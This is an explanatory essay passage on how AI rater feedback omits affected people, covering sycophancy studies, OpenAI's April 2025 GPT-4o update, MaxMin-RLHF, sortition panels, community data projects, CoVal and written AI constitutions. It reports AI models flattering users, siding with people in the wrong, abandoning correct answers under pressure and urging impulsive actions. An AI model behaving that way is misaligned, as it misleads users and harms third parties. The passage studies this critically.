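Separating the two causes would take an experiment that varied both the base model and the rater pool. Two pools, similar except that only one included wheelchair users, would each supply the same number of ratings on the same set of replies, including jokes about wheelchair users. A researcher would then train four reward models, one for each combination of two base models and the two pools, and test them on the choices of other wheelchair users. If including wheelchair users in the pool improved agreement for both base models, their absence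 had been causing part of the error. If agreement depended mostly on the base model, pretraining would be the larger cause.

Christian and colleagues changed the base model and kept the ratings fixed. When Ali and colleagues changed the raters instead, using the same base models, the trained models' behavior moved by a few percentage points. They compared models trained on different groups' ratings, such as men's and women's, but did not compare a mixed pool with the same pool minus one group. The base model and the raters therefore both influence the trained model, at least in small models, but nobody can yet say which matters more for a particular missing group.

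The two causes can also work together. If no wheelchair user rates anything, the reward model's scores for jokes about wheelchair users depend on other people's ratings and on what the base model learned in pretraining. Christian and colleagues found that enough ratings can reduce a bias from pretraining. The group's absence would then matter because its members weren't there to correct a bias that began in pretraining.

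### Advice about a conflict with someone else

User feedback leaves out people outside the conversation, whatever text the model learned from. If someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel and it tells them what they want to hear, the rating comes only from that pleased user, even though someone else may suffer for the answer.

Chatbots tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering users too much. They compared 11 AI models with human advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models on average took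 the poster's side 51 percent of the time.

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. Their 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 participants in the United States, both preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot over eight rounds. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

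| Flattering AI compared with unflattering AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Repairing the relationship meant actions such as apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behavior. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received unflattering replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattering ones. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A third experiment, added in the 2026 paper, found the same effects on people's judgments whether they thought the reply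 came from a person or an AI.

The replies that made an apology less likely got better ratings. A developer who trained on those ratings would reward replies that leave the other person worse off, at least when that person was owed an apology. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had judged that the other person was owed one. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to think they had done nothing wrong.

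The comparison also doesn't show whether flattery caused the difference, because the unflattering AI disapproved of what people had done and the experiments had no neutral version. Flattery may have made people more stubborn, or criticism may have made them more willing to apologize, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that they had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

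*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, did include a neutral AI, which presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. This is evidence against the simple explanation that flattery turns users against the people they have quarreled with. It doesn't contradict the finding on apologies, because Cheng and colleagues measured different things and used a critical AI for comparison. But a neutral AI might do little better than a flattering one at prompting an apology.

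Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabelled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. This comes closer to showing what preference data would record. In all, 54.6 percent chose the flattering AI. They tended to say it understood them best and made conversation easy, whereas people who preferred the challenging AI more often praised its advice as objective. A click on the preferred reply doesn't record why the user preferred it, so a reward model can't separate answers that treat the other person fairly from answers that make the user feel understood.

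### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Cheng and colleagues warn that training on users' approval could make models more sycophantic, but they did not test this by training a model. The closest thing to a large-scale test happened by accident, when OpenAI, which had about 500 million weekly users, added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training. The update finished rolling out on April 25, and by that Sunday the company could see that something was wrong with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

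According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Anger and impulsive actions often affect other people, but OpenAI's account focuses on risks to users, such as emotional over-reliance and harm to their mental health, and doesn't describe harm to anyone else.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. The company's expert testers were not asking for advice about their own lives, and some of them noticed something that the users' ratings did not reveal. They felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy, and no evaluation at that stage measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

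This episode supports, but doesn't prove, the idea that training on user approval makes a model more agreeable. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-up signal. The company also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the days before it withdrew the update, so users' reactions may have helped expose the problem as well as cause it.

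OpenAI said afterward that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help a user who regrets following bad advice a month later, but it does not help the other person in the quarrel, whose satisfaction is not measured. The company also said it was exploring broader, democratic feedback on its models' default behavior, which could in principle include people affected by advice given to someone else.

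### Accuracy and approval

Users may tolerate a good deal of inaccuracy as long as an AI system is agreeable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One had no special instructions, and the others were told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. The researchers asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer.

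| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Agreement with users' stated views |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 54.8% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 89.5% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions with one of the versions, and had another 198 use one for feedback on emails they had written. People rated the version that put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary version. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. A developer who relied on these ratings would avoid the most accurate version but would see no reason to avoid the one that gave way on almost everything.

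The results also suggest that users reward flattery only up to a point. The ordinary version already agreed with users most of the time, and further agreement didn't measurably increase approval. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference. The accuracy figures come from separate automated tests, so they don't show that users were misled in these conversations. The researchers also detected no difference among the four versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails.

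One email in the study was a complaint to a property manager about noisy upstairs neighbors. The people who wrote it rated the AI, and a language model graded the text using English-language exam criteria. Nobody represented the neighbors, who might have explained, for example, that a new baby was keeping them awake too. A reply that helped the writer make a one-sided complaint could therefore score well on every measure.

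### What the absent person would add

The evidence on conflicts partly establishes that missing ratings lead a model to learn errors. The other person in the conflict certainly doesn't rate the reply, and several experiments found that users tend to prefer replies that take their side. The GPT-4o episode makes it likely that training on such preferences can change a deployed model. But none of these studies asked the other person to rate anything, so it is an inference that their ratings would correct the error.

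Suppose 70 percent of users prefer a reply that takes their side to a balanced one, but only 10 percent of the people they quarreled with prefer that reply. A reward model trained only on users' ratings would score the one-sided reply 0.85 higher than the balanced one. If the model were trained on equal numbers of ratings from both groups, support for the one-sided reply would fall to 40 percent, and that reply would score 0.41 lower than the balanced one. These percentages are invented, but a researcher could measure the real ones by recruiting pairs of people who had quarreled and showing both the same replies.

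The other person in a quarrel would be biased too. Each might want a chatbot that took their own side, and a balanced reply might win only because it was everybody's second choice. An outsider could often judge the reply just as well. The Reddit users who ruled against 2,000 posters had no stake in those conflicts, and OpenAI believes its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy before the update. In many quarrels, the main problem may be that only the person who asked judges the reply, and a paid rater who had never met either person could correct that.

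But the Reddit users and the paid rater have only the user's version of events. If someone writes that they kept a friend waiting for an hour to teach them a lesson about punctuality, an outsider can tell that this was unkind, but only the friend can add that they had been late earlier because they were at the hospital.

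## Attempts to bring missing groups in, and what they achieved

A group can be missing from AI feedback because nobody recruited its members, because they couldn't take part, because they can't speak for themselves, or because the majority outvoted them. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. Hiring more raters could bring in wheelchair users, but it couldn't bring in hens. Even the three wheelchair users who joined the pool in the earlier example were still outvoted seven to six. Researchers and companies have tried several remedies, mostly on a small scale, and have rarely checked the results with the people they meant to help.

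### Rebalancing the raters a developer already has

Sana and colleagues drew a panel of 145 people from PRISM using a method borrowed from citizens' assemblies. Organizers of these assemblies often choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas, so that the members resemble the population. For this panel, the quotas matched American adults on seven traits. Many different panels could meet these quotas, so a computer program set the odds of drawing each one to make the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible.

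The researchers used the lottery to train small versions of Meta's Llama in two ways. In one, they drew a single panel and trained only on its members' 5,737 comparisons. In the other, they kept all 1,394 raters and 57,750 comparisons but weighted each rater by their chance of being drawn. They also trained the same models on all of PRISM without weights. GPT-5.2 then judged how well each model's answers followed 75 principles from a separate consultation of about 1,000 Americans.

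For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the panel version beat the unweighted version 62 percent of the time, while the weighted version beat it only 52 percent of the time. This difference is odd, because Sana and colleagues prove that the panel and weighted versions train toward the same objective, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. If demographic balance explained the panel's success, weighting should have worked about as well. Much of the panel's advantage may come from the particular 145 people drawn, or from repeated training on a small dataset. The researchers ruled out the possibility that the panel version won because training had changed it more. But their main comparison did not include a random panel of similar size, so the weighted version's two-point gain over an even split is probably the better guide to what balancing achieved.

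The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 people came from the American part of PRISM. Most of the other places went to people in Britain and elsewhere because they fit the quotas for age, religion or education.

The seven traits did not include disability, and drawing a panel could easily leave disabled people even less represented. Suppose 14 of the 1,394 raters use wheelchairs. A panel of 145 leaves out about 90 percent of the pool, so it has roughly a one-in-five chance of including none of them. A developer could add a quota for wheelchair users only if it had recorded who they were. Like weighting, a lottery can't add people who are missing from the pool, so no version of it could add a current prisoner to PRISM. Sortition corrects uneven recruitment only on traits that somebody measured, and a small group can still lose every vote on a perfectly balanced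 panel.

### Protecting the group with the lowest score

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024, along with their impossibility result, to help groups that are in the rater pool but outvoted. The developer trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains the AI system to raise whichever group's score is lowest.

Suppose a pool has 90 people who don't use wheelchairs and ten who do. The first group's reward model gives joke A a 5 and joke B a 4, while the wheelchair users' model gives A a 1 and B a 4. Ordinary training favors A because it has the higher average across the pool, 4.6 against 4. MaxMin-RLHF compares each joke's lowest group score, which is 1 for A and 4 for B, so it favors B regardless of how many wheelchair users are in the pool.

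The comparison between groups is less reliable than it seems, because a Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between scores. Adding 10 to both of the wheelchair users' scores would leave every prediction about their choices unchanged, but it would make the other 90 people the lowest-scoring group, so A would win. Mukherjee and colleagues deal with this by assuming a particular form for the reward models. This makes the scores mathematically comparable, but it doesn't establish that one point means the same amount of harm to each group. The method also protects the lowest-scoring group whether or not its complaint is fair, and that group could be people who dislike any reply that treats women as equals.

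Chakraborty and colleagues reported large gains for minorities in their own tests, without making results worse for the majority. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of these tests with smaller minorities and found that the minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's ratings, and a small group supplies too few. SharedRep-RLHF, the alternative from Mukherjee and colleagues, makes up for the shortage by also learning from everyone else's ratings.

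They compared the two methods on writing film reviews and solving school math problems. The table gives the average score of the system's answers, judged by the minority's own standard. A system trained on the groups' true preferences reached 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on math.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
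| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF for very small groups, and affected groups such as wheelchair users would be very small. In math, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority supplied 15 percent of the data, but it did worse with a 5 percent minority than with a 1 percent minority. A shortage of data can't explain that drop, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

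The researchers simulated both groups with formulas, so no real minority took part in these tests. In the review task, for example, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted a mixture of 30 percent brevity and 70 percent positivity. Both groups cared about brevity by design, which gave SharedRep-RLHF a shared preference to learn from. Wheelchair users and other people may have less in common when they judge a joke about wheelchairs. Everyone in a simulated group also had the same preferences, unlike people in real groups.

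### Going to affected communities

Some researchers have tried to include missing groups by approaching affected people directly. In STELA, an early example from 2024, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about how a language model should respond, and worked out rules from what people said. Participants could give reasons and raise problems that a choice between two replies can't record. The researchers did not train a model on the rules, so the study doesn't show whether the discussions would have changed a chatbot's behavior.

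*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop in which 16 queer people at an AI conference looked for harms in four kinds of AI system. One was a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers, trained on transcripts of therapists with their patients. Participants worried that the chatbot would pick up old clinical ideas of queerness as an illness from the transcripts. They also said it might be worth its risks for a teenager who couldn't safely see a therapist. A developer who heard only the first point might have withdrawn a service that some of these teenagers needed.

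Pranav and colleagues did not run an ordinary audit of the same systems, so they can't say whether one would have missed these harms. They acknowledge that their worksheets may have steered the four groups toward similar answers, and that people who work in AI don't represent queer people in general. Still, the participants traced harms in all four cases to choices about what to build and which data to use. If they are right, recruiting queer raters afterward would be too late to prevent some of the harms.

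Bringing an affected group into a rater pool can add to the harm its members already suffer, as in the workshop's fourth case, labeling hateful posts. Queer raters hired to recognize abuse of queer people must read it for hours. Participants noted that raters in countries that criminalize homosexuality can't explain why the material distresses them without putting themselves at risk. They also cited reporting that some raters in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour.

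In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 online workers to judge the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement. The workers marked the passages that had influenced them and explained how their own background had shaped their reaction. The researchers call this procedure reflexive annotating. Like AXLE, it is meant to draw directly on people's experience.

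Their explanations included details that a rating would not have recorded. One Black woman called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed on reflection that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke English perfectly. Another thought the skincare advertisement treated darker skin as inferior, while a third said its promise of "flawless fairness" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. A developer who had asked only one of them could have misjudged what Black women thought.

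The workers earned £9 an hour and took 32 minutes on average, which comes to about £4.80 each. In follow-up interviews with five of them, one man said that remembering childhood efforts to fit in could be emotional, and a woman said she had been uncomfortable giving personal details until she was reassured that Prolific wouldn't share them. Other workers wrote only a word or two. Arzberger and colleagues interpret some of these short answers as a choice not to put in more effort, though the workers may also have been rushing. If people with painful experiences are the most likely to hold back, the method will miss some of what it was designed to collect.

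*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes a more careful and better-paid approach. Tattle, an Indian civic technology organization, brought together 23 people to help write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether language models handle hate and sexual violence safely. The group included social workers, journalists and psychologists who had experienced such harms or worked closely with victims. Tattle limited sessions to 90 minutes once a week, opened the shared online documents only during sessions, and offered counseling. People who weren't comfortable working in the documents could contribute by talking, making this one of the few projects to lower barriers for people who would struggle with ordinary rating work.

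The contributors also changed the questions, arguing that the category "sex-related crimes" should focus on sexual violence instead. In a related project to list abusive slurs, contributors noticed that some insults aimed at women also demean sex workers, and suggested labeling slurs by profession as well.

Contributors earned 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual Indian rate, and later shared the money left in the budget. Even if all 23 people had attended all six workshops, their pay would have come to only about $4,200, or around $2 per prompt. By comparison, Lambert put a small commercial data contract at about $500,000. Tattle expected funders to find its approach too expensive for larger datasets, but these figures suggest that decent pay for affected people is not what makes such projects unaffordable. The $4,200 estimate leaves out counseling and Tattle's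 own staff, who did much of the work.

Chandhiramowuli worked on the project, so the account comes from an insider. Táíwò's objection also applies, since many contributors were professionals who work with victims. Not all contributors shared Tattle's priorities. Some journalists who had faced physical violence wondered why anyone was trying to solve online abuse. Most contributors thought Tattle should make the decisions about licensing the data to social media companies, which suggests that affected people may want a harm to stop without wanting to help decide how it is handled.

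### Criteria instead of votes

An affected person could have more influence by giving a reason than by casting one more vote, if the developer kept the reason. OpenAI tested a way to collect and keep reasons from the roughly 1,000 participants in its collective alignment exercise. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants ranked four replies to a prompt, then rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10. They could also write their own criteria, which nobody else saw or rated. After removing unclear or irrelevant entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

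In the full version of the dataset, a reply earns points for each criterion it meets, equal to the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If a wheelchair user writes "don't make the disability the punchline", rates it 10 and is the only person to rate it, that criterion is worth 10 points, because the fourth root of 1 is 1. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average is also worth 10 points, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A single person with a strong view can therefore match 16 people with a moderate one, even if that person's criterion is cruel.

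OpenAI also made a shorter version, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. One prompt came from a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The women who would lose the jobs are absent third parties. The full list included a clear moral objection to discrimination, which participants supported on average, but the short list left it out. The short list kept the challenge to the stereotype and a warning against advertising for men only. Its other two criteria appealed to the manager's self-interest by citing legal risk and the business advantages of women leaders.

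In a follow-up study with 982 people, participants preferred the reply with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's overall ordering on about three quarters of pairs. The criteria therefore capture much of what the crowd wants, but the published results don't compare affected and unaffected people. Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, and warn that training a model to maximize its scores could encourage answers that meet the criteria only superficially.

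Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, did train a model on what the public wrote. Its participants, the Americans whose 75 principles Sana and colleagues used, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 34 votes per statement, so most statements probably received no vote from a wheelchair user. Yet one of the resulting principles was to prefer replies that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. People outside a small group can evidently support a principle that protects it, even if they might overlook the harm in a particular joke. The project's 2024 paper reported that a model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own, with similar ability in language and math.

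### Simulated people and human advocates

A developer could also ask a language model to play the missing people. This costs little, distresses nobody, and can nominally cover prisoners or people not yet born. The method described earlier in which simulated people can veto a reply works this way.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested language models as stand-ins for human participants in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), comparing four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers often resembled outsiders' ideas of a group more than what its members wrote, and they varied less than people's answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the first problem partly to web text, which seldom records who wrote it, so much of what a model learns about a group may come from other people.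 The second problem arises because training rewards likely answers. If 60 percent of wheelchair users find a joke demeaning and the model always gives the most likely answer, all of a hundred simulated wheelchair users will find it demeaning.

Better models or more varied prompts may reduce these errors, but somebody has to check whether they do. A developer can compare simulated answers from wheelchair users with real ones, but it would be simulating prisoners because it had no real answers from them. A simulation also can't supply private facts, such as why the friend in the earlier quarrel had been late, though it might still help if it led the chatbot to ask.

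For animals and future people, the alternative is a human advocate, but no leading developer appears to have given one a formal role in rating replies or writing principles. An advocate for hens could at least tell raters that the farmer's question about the shed concerns the birds' welfare as well as arithmetic. The developer would have to choose between, say, a poultry vet and an animal rights campaigner, who might recommend very different numbers. Evidence from the animals could narrow the disagreement. For example, researchers have measured how hard hens will push against a weighted door to reach a nest, which shows how much they want one.

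### Principles that cover people who are absent

Written principles could in theory deal with every cause of absence at once. If a developer requires its AI system to show equal concern for everyone a reply affects, the rule covers the employee a manager plans to dismiss, the prisoner without internet access and the guest in the wheelchair, even if none of them is recruited or wins a vote. A principle can cover everyone a general-purpose chatbot might affect, while no rater pool could include them all. It is also a more justified guide to behavior than a majority's taste, if people are owed equal treatment whether or not others approve.

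Declarations of equality helped some enslaved people win their freedom, but courts did not always apply them to Black people. The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 declared that all men are born free and equal. Elizabeth Freeman and Quock Walker, who had both been held as slaves there, still had to sue for their freedom. Both won within three years, and the state's chief justice told a jury that slavery was inconsistent with the constitution. The Declaration of Independence also says that all men are created equal, but in the *Dred Scott* case in 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that it was not meant to include Black people.

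Someone must therefore write a principle, interpret it and let affected people challenge the interpretation. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any employee can propose a change to the Spec, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can also suggest changes, and OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many, but the company decides which to adopt. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and so needs rulings to settle unclear ones.

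The Model Spec also contains a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, developers and users disagree. People outside the conversation give no instructions, so they have no place in it. Their protection depends on the limits OpenAI sets, including its aim of preventing serious harm to users or others, and a demeaning joke at a party may not count as serious. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user's request to be roasted should generally override the default against abuse. In the party example, the speaker makes the request but the guest is roasted. The principle would have to distinguish between these cases, and the model would have to detect the difference. Faithfulness to human intent, one of the five values in the October 2026 version, raises a similar problem, because only the speaker has told the model what they want.

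Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses third parties more directly. It asks Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as those it talks to, and to be considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. It also tells Claude to consider non-human beings whose interests matter morally, which could include the hens. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses the constitution during training to criticize and revise its own responses. The constitution gives absent people some protection, but Claude has to work out what they would object to.

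ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that experts in law, psychology and philosophy helped with the constitution. The company has since widened its consultations, and Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics*, describes talks with religious and philosophical thinkers. These talks could help address a criticism in Lawfare that the constitution is "aggressively 'WEIRD'" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) because it treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. A monk may well notice assumptions that the drafters share. But institutions can already reach scholars and religious leaders easily, much as state senators could reach the Boston anti-suffragists.

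Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, recommend tying the constitution's ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An outside standard would make it harder for a company to redefine "harm" when the old meaning became inconvenient. It would help most with grave questions, such as whether a reply supports forced labor in prisons, and much less with judging a joke. Human rights law also wasn't written to protect animals.

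Principles can't replace information about what affected people experience. Even a model that applies equal concern could miss the insult in "autism makes you smart", as GPT-4 largely did. A developer could look for such errors by showing disabled people the replies that a model classifies as allowed by its principles and asking them what it got wrong. OpenAI's collective alignment exercise did not keep a small group's answers separate from the crowd's, but this check would need to, because a complaint that only the group's members make may be the one the principle was written to address.
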